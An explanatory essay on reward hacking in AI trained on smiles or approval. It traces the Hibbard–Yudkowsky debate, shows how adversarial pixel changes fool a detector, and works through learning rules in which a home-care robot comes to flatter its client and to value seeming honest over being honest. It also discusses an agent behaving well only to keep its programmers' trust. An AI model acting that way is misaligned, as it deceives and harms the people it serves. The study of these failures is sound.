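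| The recognizer identifies smiles correctly, but smiles are not happiness | The client's polite smiles bring reward while she is miserable | Only if it recognizes happiness itself, and not just smiles |
| The machine understands the difference but still pursues the reward | The robot can tell that she is miserable, but keeps producing polite smiles | Not by itself, because the robot already recognizes the difference |

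Hibbard's 2006 replies mostly concern the drawing. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky also considered a recognizer that accepted exactly the expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it would appear to work. Once it was powerful enough, Yudkowsky wrote, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying them. His 2011 paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, again argues that even a recognizer that excluded every molecular smiley face and tiny doll would reward a machine for turning matter into as many smiling human faces as possible.

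Hibbard could reply that he never proposed a reward for smiles alone. He wanted machines to consider voices and body language as well, and later to value long-term happiness. A recognizer that measured happiness itself would give no reward for a face wired into a smile. Building one is much harder than building a smile recognizer, because people's expressions only loosely match their feelings.

A different problem arises when a machine understands human happiness but isn't motivated by it. The home-care robot may have learned separate concepts of its client's happiness and the shape of her mouth, but its reward still comes from the smile detector. Improving the robot's world model makes it better at predicting what will trigger the detector, including things its designers would hate. The improvement helps only if the designers build the concept of happiness into the reward rule, or otherwise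 get the robot to value happiness, while they can still correct the robot.

Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails because a machine can have an excellent world model and a crude reward rule, just as a person can know that a diet drink contains no sugar and still enjoy its sweetness. Yudkowsky repeated this argument in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), writing that cognitive power alone does not prevent the smiley-face outcome. But a crude reward rule doesn't guarantee that the machine will pursue the detector's output. The AI researcher Alex Turner disputes that training on a reward usually produces an agent that wants the reward.

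### Why an accurate recognizer can still fail

Engineers usually measure a recognizer's accuracy on a sample of images similar to those in its training set. A machine that pursues the recognizer's score does not take a sample. It looks for whatever scores highest, and a high score can come from real happiness or from a mistake:

score = actual happiness + error

If the machine chooses the option with the highest score, it tends to choose one whose score is much too high. The more options it can search, the larger the errors it can find.

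Suppose the home-care robot could arrange a million scenes in front of its camera. The detector is right about 999,900 of them, an accuracy of 99.99%, but gives very high scores to the other 100, in which nobody is smiling. A robot that picked scenes at random would choose one of these mistakes about once in 10,000 tries. A robot that searched for the highest score would choose a mistake every time if any of the 100 scored higher than the best real smile.

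Such mistakes can be easy to find. For example, a very simple detector might take a gray image of 256 by 256 pixels, multiply each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001, and add up the results. The client looks bored, and her image scores 0.2.

If random flicker makes each pixel brighter or darker by 0.01, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.003. But someone who knows the weights can brighten every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darken every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. None of the effects cancel, and the score rises by:

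65,536 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.66

The bored client now scores about 0.86, which passes the robot's threshold of 0.85. A person comparing the two images would hardly notice a difference, because no pixel changed by more than 1% of the brightness scale.

Researchers call inputs like this adversarial examples. Real neural networks do more than add up pixels, but a similar method works on many of them. It calculates how each pixel affects the score, then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score. Tests on ordinary photographs rarely reveal the weakness, because the necessary pattern almost never occurs by chance. Engineers can add adversarial examples to the training set, which makes new ones harder to find, but building a recognizer that withstands every such search remains very difficult.

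Hibbard's plan could therefore be unsafe even if he was right that recognizers would become more accurate than people. The recognizer would have to stay accurate on the images that a superintelligence searched out, and accuracy on ordinary faces is weak evidence that it would. The arithmetic also doesn't show that the machine would choose smiley faces in particular, and the highest-scoring image might look meaningless to a person.

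### Loosemore's attack on the argument

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that all such scenarios are incoherent. The title refers to psychologist Gary Marcus's remark that a computer programmed to maximize human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore also criticized Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had suggested that a superintelligence might rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, so it is odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent.

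Loosemore's main argument is that a highly intelligent machine would know its own limits: its concepts have unclear boundaries, its probabilities contain errors and it has to cut long calculations short. If its programmers told it that the dopamine plan conflicted with their intentions and must come from a design error, the scenario would continue only if the machine replied that it did not care. Loosemore thinks this reply would require the machine to treat its own conclusions as beyond doubt, which he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A machine that knew it was fallible could not consistently accept this doctrine, so he expects it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

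If a machine's goal is to do what its programmers meant, their protest is evidence that it has misunderstood them, and a fallible machine should take that evidence seriously. But a machine that pursues a detector's score has not drawn a false conclusion. The home-care robot can plan to hold a photograph up to its own camera without believing that the photograph is happy or that its designers would approve. It only needs to predict correctly that the photograph will score above 0.85. Doubts about its own reasoning might lead it to test several photographs first.

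Loosemore also blamed the scenarios on the assumption that an AI would represent both facts and goals as explicit logical statements. He pointed out that nobody had built such a machine with anything like human abilities. He preferred systems in which many small parts adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, so that no single badly worded goal can control the whole system. He cited the roughly seven billion human beings as working examples of this design.

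Like the systems he preferred, neural networks spread their knowledge over many small parts, yet people can find adversarial examples for them. Distributed knowledge offers limited protection if one number still determines what the system learns to pursue.

Loosemore makes a better point about checking the machine's motives. In his 2011 paper, Yudkowsky considered adding code that would compare those motives with the programmers' intentions. He thought this was an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximize the programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without asking them first.

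The answer depends on how the check works. If the machine cannot carry out any plan until the programmers approve it, then it also needs their approval before rewiring their brains, and Loosemore is right. But Yudkowsky's worry stands if their approval is one more quantity for the machine to maximize. His worry applies to Hibbard's 2004 design, because it uses people's agreement as a reward.

### The error that Hibbard admitted

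In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged a mistake in his 2001, 2004 and 2008 publications. By 2008 he wanted machines to value the "long-term life satisfaction" of all other intelligent minds. The mistake was that the machine would maximize its reward by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy.

Suppose the home-care client needs friends, music and less pain in her knee to be satisfied with her life. It might be easier for a sufficiently powerful machine to alter her brain so that a chair by the window is enough. She would be satisfied for years and say so honestly. The recognizer would detect her satisfaction correctly, so a more accurate one would not prevent this.

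Hibbard described this as an instance of a general problem with reinforcement learning that the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had already written about. He replaced the idea with a new design in another paper that year. The problem still matters for current proposals. In 2025, for example, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton suggested training agents on measured outcomes and user feedback.

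Hibbard did not accept the smiley-face argument. He wrote that he had already explained what was wrong with it, and that his admission of the true error made it moot. He had always denied that a good recognizer would mistake a drawing for a face. But the error he admitted is close to the case in *Magical Categories* where the recognizer works perfectly and the machine wires people's faces into smiles. In both cases, the machine gets its reward by changing people. In Hibbard's case, though, the people really are satisfied, so a critic has to explain what is wrong with satisfying them this way.

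### What modern machine learning changed

Some later writers defend Hibbard by pointing to the success of machine learning. Programs can now generate human faces that seem to leave out nothing important, which suggests that machines can learn complicated visual concepts from examples. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* describes a test in which covering the sky in a picture of a tank made no difference to a modern image classifier's output, but covering the tank's treads did.

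One comparison in *Magical Categories* has also aged badly. Yudkowsky ridiculed the hope of getting winning chess moves by training a neural network on winning and losing games. Neural networks are now central to strong chess programs, although many of these programs also search through possible moves. When one of Yudkowsky's critics asked a language model about the molecular smiley faces, its answer distinguished them from what people want.

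Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never doubted a superintelligence would understand what people want, and that the hard part is getting it to care. His 2006 remark that the machine is the code supports this reading. But in *Magical Categories* he called the real problem "one of communication", meaning the problem of conveying the boundaries of categories such as "good", which he thought no training set could fully specify. That is a claim about what a machine can learn from examples, and progress since 2008 has weakened it. His writings contain both arguments, so each side can quote him accurately.

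The progress helps Hibbard's case because his plan requires a good recognizer before anyone builds a superintelligence, and building one first now looks much more achievable than it did in 2006. The language model's answer is weaker evidence. It shows that the model can classify a scene described to it, but not what would happen if engineers used the model's judgments as a reward and a powerful agent searched for scenes that the model overrated. A model trained to please its users would also give the answer they wanted to hear.

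Better learning can make a happiness recognizer copy human mistakes more closely. Engineers train the recognizer on labels from people who watch videos and judge who seems happy. If the judges make consistent mistakes, such as taking polite smiles for joy, the recognizer predicts their labels best by learning those mistakes too. With enough data, it may learn very accurately who looks happy to a human judge. An agent rewarded by that recognizer would have reason to make people look happy to a judge, whatever they felt.

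### Trials with facial reactions

Researchers have used facial reactions as a training signal on a small scale. Besides Weber and colleagues' joke-telling robot, three projects used them to train software to draw, perform tasks and explore.

Jaques and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, improved Sketch RNN, a program that draws simple sketches of animals, vehicles and everyday objects. Their web app showed users the sketches and recorded their faces with a webcam. A neural network estimated how strongly each face expressed amusement, contentment, surprise, sadness and concentration. The researchers compared each estimate with that user's average expression, because people's resting faces differ. The home-care robot uses a fixed threshold, so it needs a similar correction.

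In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recorded the facial reactions of people watching an agent perform a task imperfectly, and trained a neural network to connect those reactions to measures of how well the agent was doing. The network could rank events in the task by reward using recorded reactions, and it improved the agent's behavior using live ones. It could also use people's reactions to evaluate the movements of a robot handling objects, a task it had not been trained on.

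In this design, the network learns what a reaction indicates about the task instead of treating a smile as valuable in itself. It could in principle learn that people laugh when the agent blunders, whereas a detector that rewards every smile would reward the blunder.

In *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) trained a reward function on people's spontaneous smiles and used it to guide an agent through its surroundings. The aim was to encourage useful exploration, not to make people happy. The agent kept going longer, covered more ground and had fewer collisions than agents using other methods. The data it gathered also helped other programs learn several visual tasks faster.

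The three projects show that a program can use facial reactions to improve its performance on a narrow task. They do not test whether the reward still reflects happiness when a capable agent pursues it. The sketching program could only draw, and the other agents could only act within their tasks. None was set up to deceive the people it learned from or to change what pleased them.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky would both have expected these successes. Yudkowsky thought that a machine rewarded for smiles would behave well as long as pleasing people was its only way to get smiles, and he warned in his essay for Edge that early results would seem to validate the method. One reader of *Magical Categories* suggested that a machine able to foresee its future powers might behave well mainly to keep its programmers' trust.

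A more informative trial would give the agent an easy way to earn reward without pleasing anyone. For example, researchers could leave a photograph of a smiling face within reach of the home-care robot and record whether it spent more of its time holding the photograph up to its camera as training went on.

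## Why the cue gets the credit during learning

The home-care robot could learn to distinguish a client's happiness from her smiles and still come to value only the smiles. Both concepts are usually active when a reward arrives, and credit assignment determines how much value each one gains. The standard learning rules give more value to whatever predicts the reward best. The robot's reward comes from a smile detector, so smiles predict it better than happiness does.

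### Two learning rules

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for how animals learn that a signal, such as a light or a tone, predicts food or a shock. In their model, an animal learns more from an outcome the less it expected it. After each trial, the strength of every signal that was present changes by:

ΔV_i = α_i β (λ − ΣV)

| Symbol | In an animal experiment | For the home-care robot |
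|---|---|---|
| V_i | How strongly signal i makes the animal expect the outcome | The value of concept i |
| ΔV_i | The change in that strength after one trial | The change in that value after one visit |
| α_i | The signal's salience, or how noticeable it is, from 0 to 1 | How prominent the concept is in the world model |
| β | How quickly the outcome produces learning, from 0 to 1 | How quickly the reward produces learning |
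| λ | The total strength the outcome can support, or 0 if it does not occur | The reward, 1 or 0 |
| ΣV | The combined strength of all the signals present | The reward the robot predicted |

The part in parentheses is the prediction error. Suppose the dance record is the only active concept and α × β is 0.1. The first smile raises the record's value from 0 to 0.1. The second adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09, and each later smile adds less as the prediction approaches 1.

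Because ΣV adds up every signal present, all of them share one error. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) describes this as competition for a limited amount of strength. If one signal already predicts the outcome, the others gain nothing. A signal can also lose strength while the rewards continue. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* gives the example of a barista who gets a $1 tip from each of two regular customers. When they come in together, she expects $2. If she gets only $1, she lowers her expectations of both. Animals trained in a similar way also respond less to each signal afterward.

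The rule also applies to machines. Siegel and Allan point out that it is mathematically equivalent to the delta rule, which adjusts simple neural networks to reduce their average squared error.

The second rule, called temporal-difference learning, deals with rewards that come later:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Δw_i = η x_i δ

Here s is the situation the agent was just in, s′ is the one that followed, and r is the reward the agent received on the way. V(s) and V(s′) are the value function's estimates for the two situations. The discount factor, γ, reduces the weight of later rewards, and δ is the error. In the simplest version, the value of a situation is the sum of the weights of the concepts active in it. The weight of concept i is w_i, and x_i is 1 if the concept was active in s and 0 otherwise. The learning rate, η, sets the size of each correction.

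If γ is 0 and all signals are equally salient, the two rules are the same. When γ is larger, a concept can gain value by leading to something that already has value. Suppose an animal learns that a light brings food, and then that a tone comes just before the light. It begins to respond to the tone, although the tone never came with food.

### A client who sometimes smiles when she is not well

Suppose the home-care client is well on half of the robot's visits. She smiles with probability 0.9 when she is well and 0.2, perhaps out of politeness, when she is not. The detector works perfectly, so the reward is 1 if she smiles and 0 if she doesn't. These numbers are invented, and they make smiles a far better sign of wellbeing than the studies of real faces suggest.

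At first the robot has a concept of her wellbeing but not of her smile. It also has a baseline, the value it gives every visit regardless of her condition. Its best predictions are 0.9 when she is well and 0.2 when she is not, so the baseline settles at 0.2 and wellbeing gets a weight of 0.7. The average squared error is 0.125, the lowest that any choice of baseline and weight can achieve.

The robot then forms a concept of her smile, which starts with a weight of 0. There are four kinds of visit:

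| Client | Visits in 100 | Predicted reward | Actual reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well and smiling | 45 | 0.9 | 1 | +0.1 |
| Well and not smiling | 5 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Unwell and smiling | 10 | 0.2 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Unwell and not smiling | 40 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Each concept's weight changes according to the sum of the errors on the visits when that concept is active. For the smile, the errors total 45 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.8 = 12.5, so its weight rises. For wellbeing, they total 45 × 0.1 − 5 × 0.9 = 0, so its weight does not change at first.

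Once the smile has a weight of 0.1, the robot correctly predicts a reward of 1 when the client is well and smiling. Those visits no longer push the weight on wellbeing up, but the five visits when she is well and doesn't smile still push it down. The errors on visits when she is well now add up to −4.5, so the weight on wellbeing starts to fall.

The weights keep changing until the errors are gone, which happens when the smile has a weight of 1 and wellbeing and the baseline each have a weight of 0. No other set of weights predicts the reward correctly on all four kinds of visit.

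More experience therefore makes the robot care less about wellbeing for its own sake. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes the general tendency of learning to keep bringing an agent's desires closer to its reward function, including the parts its designers would not want.

### Wellbeing as a means to smiles

Statisticians would say that the smile screens off wellbeing from the reward. Once the robot has seen whether the client is smiling, learning whether she is well does not improve its prediction:

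P(reward | smile, well) = P(reward | smile, unwell) = 1

Her wellbeing still predicts the reward before her face shows anything. She smiles with probability 0.9 if she is well and 0.2 if she is not. With γ close to 1, temporal-difference learning gives these two situations values of about 0.9 and 0.2, provided the value function can distinguish the moment before she reacts from the reaction itself. The robot therefore has a reason to make her well, but only because that makes her more likely to smile.

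If a stroke weakened her facial muscles, she could be well all day without smiling. Her wellbeing would then stop leading to reward, and over many visits it would lose its value as a means of getting reward.

The same reasoning applies to every step between wellbeing and reward. If the detector sometimes mistakes a grimace for a smile, its reading predicts the reward better than the smile does. A robot with a concept of that reading would shift credit from the smile to the reading. Of the steps an agent can represent, credit tends to move toward the one closest to the reward.

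Byrnes's short-term predictors, which extend built-in reactions to learned concepts, partly protect people from this. In *Social drives 1*, he explains that without them, only the sight of a spider would produce negative reward, so people would eventually learn that a hidden spider is harmless. They could see a spider, close their eyes and feel better. Concern for a friend who is out of sight could fade in the same way.

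Timing can favor cues too. Many reinforcement learning programs keep a fading record, called an eligibility trace, of which concepts were recently active. When an error occurs, concepts with a stronger trace receive more of the correction. The textbook chapter *Eligibility Traces* explains that the trace shrinks at each step by a factor equal to the discount factor times the trace-decay parameter.

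If those numbers are 0.99 and 0.9, about 32% of the trace remains after 10 steps and 0.3% after 50. A compliment that makes the client smile at once therefore gets nearly full credit, while the exercises that will keep her walking next spring get almost none through the trace. Temporal-difference learning can still credit the exercises through intermediate steps, such as a stronger knee, but only after the robot has learned to value those steps.

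### Helping or flattering

Now suppose the robot can choose between helping the client and flattering her. Helping makes her well with probability 0.8, so it leads to a smile with probability:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

Flattery makes her smile with probability 0.85 whether she is well or not, and leaves her as likely to be well as before, 0.5.

Before the robot has a concept of smiles, it prefers helping, because its value function gives helping 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.76 and flattery only 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.55. Once the smile gets all the credit, helping still scores 0.76, but flattery scores 0.85. The robot then flatters her, although this makes her less likely to be well.

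The change is gradual. The table shows the average result when the robot learns from one visit at a time with a learning rate of 0.1. The scores are calculated from unrounded weights.

| Visits since the robot formed a concept of smiles | Weight of wellbeing | Weight of smile | Score for helping | Score for flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
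| 200 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The robot's preference switches to flattery after about 175 visits, though neither the client nor the reward has changed. The robot doesn't have to try flattery first, because it learns the value of smiles from ordinary visits and its world model predicts that flattery will produce them.

Byrnes writes in *Social drives 1* that people promptly unlearn desires that fail to predict reward. In this example, smiles and wellbeing don't match on 15 visits in 100. If mismatches were less frequent, wellbeing would keep its value for longer.

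The robot might start to favor flattery even without a concept of smiles. If it tried flattery, it would receive an average reward of 0.85, more than the 0.55 it had predicted. Its concept of flattery would be active at the time, so that concept would gain value directly.

Helping would be chosen over flattery if helping made the client well in more than about 93% of cases, or if flattery made her smile in less than 76% of cases, though the designers would then be relying on her being hard to flatter.

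### When smiles and wellbeing always coincide

Suppose instead that during training the client smiles whenever she is well and at no other time. A robot will then predict every reward correctly whether it gives all the weight to the smile, all to wellbeing, or half to each. More visits of the same kind cannot show which weighting is right.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule still produces an answer, because concepts that are always active together gain value in proportion to their salience. Suppose the smile has a salience of 0.6, wellbeing has a salience of 0.2, and β is 0.5. Leaving the baseline aside, their values grow like this on visits when she is well and smiling:

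| Visit | Error before learning | Value of smile afterward | Value of wellbeing afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| After many visits | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The smile is three times as salient, so it ends up with three times the value. Psychologists call this overshadowing. A smile would probably be more salient to the robot than wellbeing, because a smile is visible in a single video frame, while judging how someone's life is going may take weeks.

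This division lasts only while smiling and wellbeing coincide. If the client smiles on a bad day, the robot predicts 0.75 and receives 1, so the smile gains value. If she is well but doesn't smile, the robot predicts 0.25 and receives 0, so wellbeing loses value. A robot that stopped learning would keep the original division.

Facial expressions can overshadow other signals in people. Siegel and Allan describe experiments by Lanzetta and Orr in which a tone and a photograph of a happy or fearful face came before an electric shock. Participants learned little about the tone when the face was fearful. A fearful face already suggests danger, so this doesn't show that a smile would overshadow other signals as strongly when the outcome is pleasant.

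The three-to-one split is only a rough guide to what animals do. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) point to experiments in which overshadowing weakened with longer training or longer signals. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, extra training would not change the split.

### Kamin's blocking experiment

The order in which an agent learns about two signals can matter as much as their salience. Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, reported experiments with hungry rats that pressed a bar for food. He occasionally played a noise, turned on a light, or did both for three minutes, then gave the rats a brief shock. Rats that expected a shock pressed the bar less. Kamin measured this with a ratio that was 0.50 when a signal had no effect on pressing and 0 when pressing stopped.

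| Training | Ratio when tested with the light alone |
|---|---|
| 8 trials of noise and light together | 0.05 |
| 16 trials of noise, then 8 of noise and light together | 0.45 |
| 24 trials of noise only | 0.44 |

The first two groups had the same eight pairings of light and shock. The first group became afraid of the light, but the second reacted to it about as little as rats that had never had the light paired with a shock. The second group's earlier training with the noise had blocked learning about the light.

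The rats noticed the light, though Kamin first suspected they hadn't. When he added it for the first time, the ratio of 153 trained rats rose from 0.02 to 0.15, so its appearance had disturbed them. He concluded that animals learn about a signal only when the outcome surprises them. The Rescorla-Wagner rule expresses this idea. After 16 trials with the noise, ΣV is close to λ, so the error is close to 0 and the light gains almost nothing.

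Kamin also used this idea to explain overshadowing. When he trained rats with a light and a faint noise together, the ratio was 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise. Rats normally learned about the light much faster than the noise, so the light may have come to predict the shock first and then blocked learning about the noise. With a shock four times as strong, rats learned quickly about both signals, and the overshadowing disappeared.

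If the home-care robot learns about smiles first, they could block it from learning to value wellbeing in the same way. By the time it has formed a concept of wellbeing, smiles already predict every reward, so there is no prediction error left for it to learn from.

The order of learning could also help the designers. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* describes a squirrel that learns to find fallen fruit by a tree's shape in a season when the tree has no smell. When the smell returns, the squirrel learns little about it, even though the smell is more noticeable than the shape. Similarly, a robot that learned to value wellbeing first might learn little about smiles, but only if the two always occurred together. In the earlier example, the robot also learned about wellbeing first, but the smile still got all the credit because one sometimes occurred without the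 other.

### Failures to replicate blocking

Blocking has proved harder to reproduce than textbooks suggest. *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reported 15 experiments with mice and rats, none of which produced a significant blocking effect. Most were similar to published studies, and the last, with 60 rats, followed one exactly. The combined results were nearly eight times as likely if there was no blocking effect as if there was one.

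The exact replication provides only limited evidence because the rats in both groups hardly responded to the added signal, so prior training had little room to reduce their response. But when Maes and colleagues left out that experiment and two others with the same weakness, the remaining results still favored no blocking by about six to one.

The psychologist Fabian Soto replied that theory already predicts when blocking should occur, depending on whether the two signals reach the animal through the same sense. According to *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, the response by Maes and colleagues, he noted that 10 of the 15 experiments used signals from the same sense. His objection doesn't cover the other five failures.

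Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, argued that the experiments had tested a distorted version of Kamin's effect. He questioned how noticeable and independent the signals were, the reliance on a single type of control group, and the use of several test trials, whereas Kamin had reported results from only the first.

Maes and colleagues accept that blocking exists, since many other studies have found it in species from snails to humans. They conclude that it depends heavily on details of the procedure, and that researchers don't know which ones matter. This weakens any claim that a child who learns to value smiles cannot then learn to value wellbeing for its own sake.

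The failures matter less for the robot, because its programmers choose its learning rule. If they choose one that reduces prediction error, smiles will get the credit in the worked example whether or not rats show blocking, because the reward depends on wellbeing only through smiles.

Animals also learn in ways that the Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot explain. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* describes experiments in which animals first learned that two signals together predicted an outcome, and then that one of them predicted it alone. Afterward they responded less to the other signal, even though it had been absent during the second stage. The rule cannot change the strength of an absent signal. A learner that can might stop using wellbeing to predict reward even sooner, since every reward for a polite smile on a bad day would weaken the link between wellbeing and reward.

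### Why seeming honest is easier to learn

Byrnes makes a similar argument about approval in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). He imagines an AI with a built-in reward for the approval of a man called Hugh, who admires honesty. Byrnes expects the AI to come to value seeming honest, although its designers hope it will value being honest.

He points out that every time Hugh rewards the AI, he expresses approval, but the AI has not necessarily been honest every time. Suppose the home-care robot writes 100 daily reports, and the client praises every report that seems honest to her:

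| | Seems honest, so she praises it | Seems dishonest, so she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest report** | 60 | 5 |
| **Dishonest report** | 20 | 15 |

Honesty helps the robot predict praise, since she praises 92% of the honest reports and 57% of the dishonest ones. But whether a report seems honest predicts her praise perfectly. Once the robot takes that into account, actual honesty adds nothing to the prediction, just as wellbeing added nothing once the robot took the smile into account. A robot that kept learning from these reports would therefore give all the credit to seeming honest.

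Byrnes considers whether the AI might learn to value honesty first and deception only later, so that its designers could stop the process in time. He doubts it, because he thinks the concept of seeming honest is easier to learn than the concept of being honest. A predictive learner constantly predicts what will happen next. How honest the AI seems affects Hugh's reaction a moment later, but whether it was actually honest may make no visible difference for months.

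This second argument is weaker than the first. The robot wrote the report and has direct access to what it knew at the time, but it cannot see inside the client's head. It might therefore learn to recognize its own lies before it learns which ones she would believe. A system trained on human writing would also have learned a lot about honesty before its first reward. Byrnes presents the claim as his opinion and offers no experiment on which concept is learned first.

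The argument from the table holds even if the robot valued honesty first, because the 25 reports that are honest or appear honest, but not both, would gradually move the credit to appearance.

### What would give wellbeing the credit

Wellbeing keeps its own weight only if the reward depends on it in a way that the smile does not capture. Suppose the designers could measure wellbeing perfectly, and made it count for half of the reward:

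reward = 0.5 × smile + 0.5 × wellbeing

The smile and wellbeing would each get a weight of 0.5. Helping would score 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.78, and flattery would score 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.675, so the robot would help. In this example, helping wins only if wellbeing makes up more than about 23% of the reward.

Kamin's rats learned about the light under similar conditions. When he made the shock four times as strong at the moment he added the light, the blocking almost disappeared, and the ratio for the light was 0.14 instead of 0.45. The noise no longer predicted the full strength of the shock, so the rats could still learn to associate the light with it.

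In another experiment, he trained rats with the noise and then left out the shock whenever the light came on with it. After one such trial, the ratio for the two signals together was 0.31, while rats that heard the noise without the light or the shock were still at 0.02. The first group had already begun to treat the light as a sign of safety. Similarly, if the robot received no reward for smiles on the client's bad days, its concept of a bad day would gain negative value.

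To shift the credit from smiles to wellbeing, the designers need some visits on which her smiles don't match her wellbeing and the reward follows her wellbeing. More visits of the same kind, a better world model or a more accurate smile detector would not help, because the reward would still depend on smiles alone. But if the designers measure wellbeing with a questionnaire, her answers will predict the reward better than her wellbeing does, and the credit will go to the answers.

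## What the trained agent ends up wanting

Two home-care robots could predict every reward in training correctly and still want different things. Suppose one relies on its concept of the client's smile, and the other on a set of habits, such as playing a dance record after lunch. If the client moved to a hospital with no record player, the first robot would look for new ways to make her smile, while the second might do nothing. Researchers disagree about whether training would produce the first kind of robot or the second.

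### Turner's question about smiles

In 2022 Alex Turner asked other AI researchers what an AI agent would end up wanting in a simple case. An engineer watches the agent through a webcam and presses a button to reward it whenever its activities make her smile. The agent doesn't know about the webcam at first, and training continues until the agent is generally intelligent.

Turner thought it possible but improbable that the agent would kill the engineer and press the button forever, which he described as the standard answer. He also saw little support for the prediction that the agent would paralyze her face into a smile. That prediction assumes that training produces one dominant desire, and that this desire happens to match how people describe the task.

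Turner expected the trained agent to have a collection of habits, each triggered by particular situations and steering it toward something that had brought reward before. For example, it might tell a joke whenever it was near a person. He thought there was an 80% chance that it would be very hard to train an agent that, after reflection, cared only about the things people usually name, such as reward or the number of happy people. The agent might also care about something odd, such as how often it had to look at a cube in a blue room.

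A home-care robot with such habits would have less reason to tamper with its client's face, but also no reason to help her with a problem that none of its habits covered. Turner thought something would probably go wrong in his example too, though he could imagine outcomes that were "bad but not horrible".

The essay *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* distinguishes an agent that pursues a mistaken concept of happiness from one that has a mixture of goals and never pursued happiness at all. Both might please people during training. The essay compares the second agent to a product of evolution, the primates who invented condoms. They were not misapplying a concept of genetic fitness, because they had never been trying to maximize fitness. Turner's agent would be of the second kind.

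### Wentworth's argument from compactness

The AI researcher John Wentworth replied that training favors compact solutions. In a network with 1,000 internal on-off switches, a design that fixes 100 of them leaves 900 free, so 2^900 settings implement it, while a design that fixes 200 has only 2^800. The smaller design is 2^100 times as common among the possible settings, so training is more likely to find it.

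Wentworth thought a long list of separate habits would take up too much of the network. A general problem-solving routine with a few simple goals would need less space and could handle new problems. He guessed that human values come from a few tens of simple proxies, and that trained machines would probably have fewer. Pursuing their goals would also have to earn nearly the highest possible reward in training, because otherwise training would have changed those goals.

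This doesn't imply that the agent would want smiles. Wentworth allowed that other compact goals might match the button presses almost perfectly during training.

Turner objected that an agent would waste time planning every action from scratch when it could store and reuse solutions. He added that people are generally intelligent but don't pursue one simple objective in every situation. Another participant pointed out that a compact rule can generate different goals in different situations, just as a compact planning routine generates different plans.

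Wentworth and Turner then moved closer to agreement. Wentworth accepted that the agent would store solutions and learn rules of thumb for its surroundings, and Turner replied that this was roughly what he had in mind. Wentworth still expected the agent to develop a problem-solving routine that could work toward any goal it was given. A third researcher thought such a routine would appear only after training on a huge range of tasks, and that training on smiles alone would produce the habits Turner described. Nobody in the exchange had an experiment that could decide between these views.

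### Why an early habit might last

An agent starts improving its behavior before its world model includes the reward button. One reply to Turner argued that it will therefore first come to value things earlier in the chain of causes:

agent's activity → something amusing happens → engineer smiles → button press → reward

An early goal might earn the agent more than 90% of the available reward. If the agent is reluctant to abandon a habit that works, it may never replace that goal with a slightly better one. According to the reply, the agent is unlikely to settle on either the smile or the button press, and will probably value things that come before the smile, some of which might seem very strange to people.

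Suppose an agent uses an old habit 90% of the time and a new one 10% of the time, and each habit gains strength according to the total reward it brings. The old habit yields 1 per use, so it brings 90 over 100 choices. A new habit that yields 1.1 per use brings only 11 and falls further behind. One that yields 10 per use brings 100 and eventually takes over.

Under this rule, the home-care robot might never switch from helping to flattery. In the earlier example, flattery earned only about 1.12 times as much as helping, and the robot switched because it compared the predicted results of both plans and ignored its long record of helping. Many training methods also compare each reward with the average, so the agent can come to choose a higher-reward option more often, though this happens slowly while it rarely tries that option.

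The argument therefore applies best to agents that act from habit. Its author agreed that an agent capable of strategic planning could recognize and test a better approach. But he expected the agent's values to form before that ability did, in which case the agent might use its planning to protect them.

Another mathematical sketch, *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, describes a similar "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the strategies a model explores first can determine what it finally learns. If so, two robots with the same reward rule could end up wanting different things because one happened to try jokes first and the other tried tidying.

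### Unlearning, and how an agent could avoid it

Byrnes expects early proxies to fade in the kind of agent he studies, because its value function never stops learning. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he distinguishes value-function updates from learning facts. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes your world model without changing your desires. But you gradually lose the desire to do an activity you used to enjoy if it becomes unpleasant.

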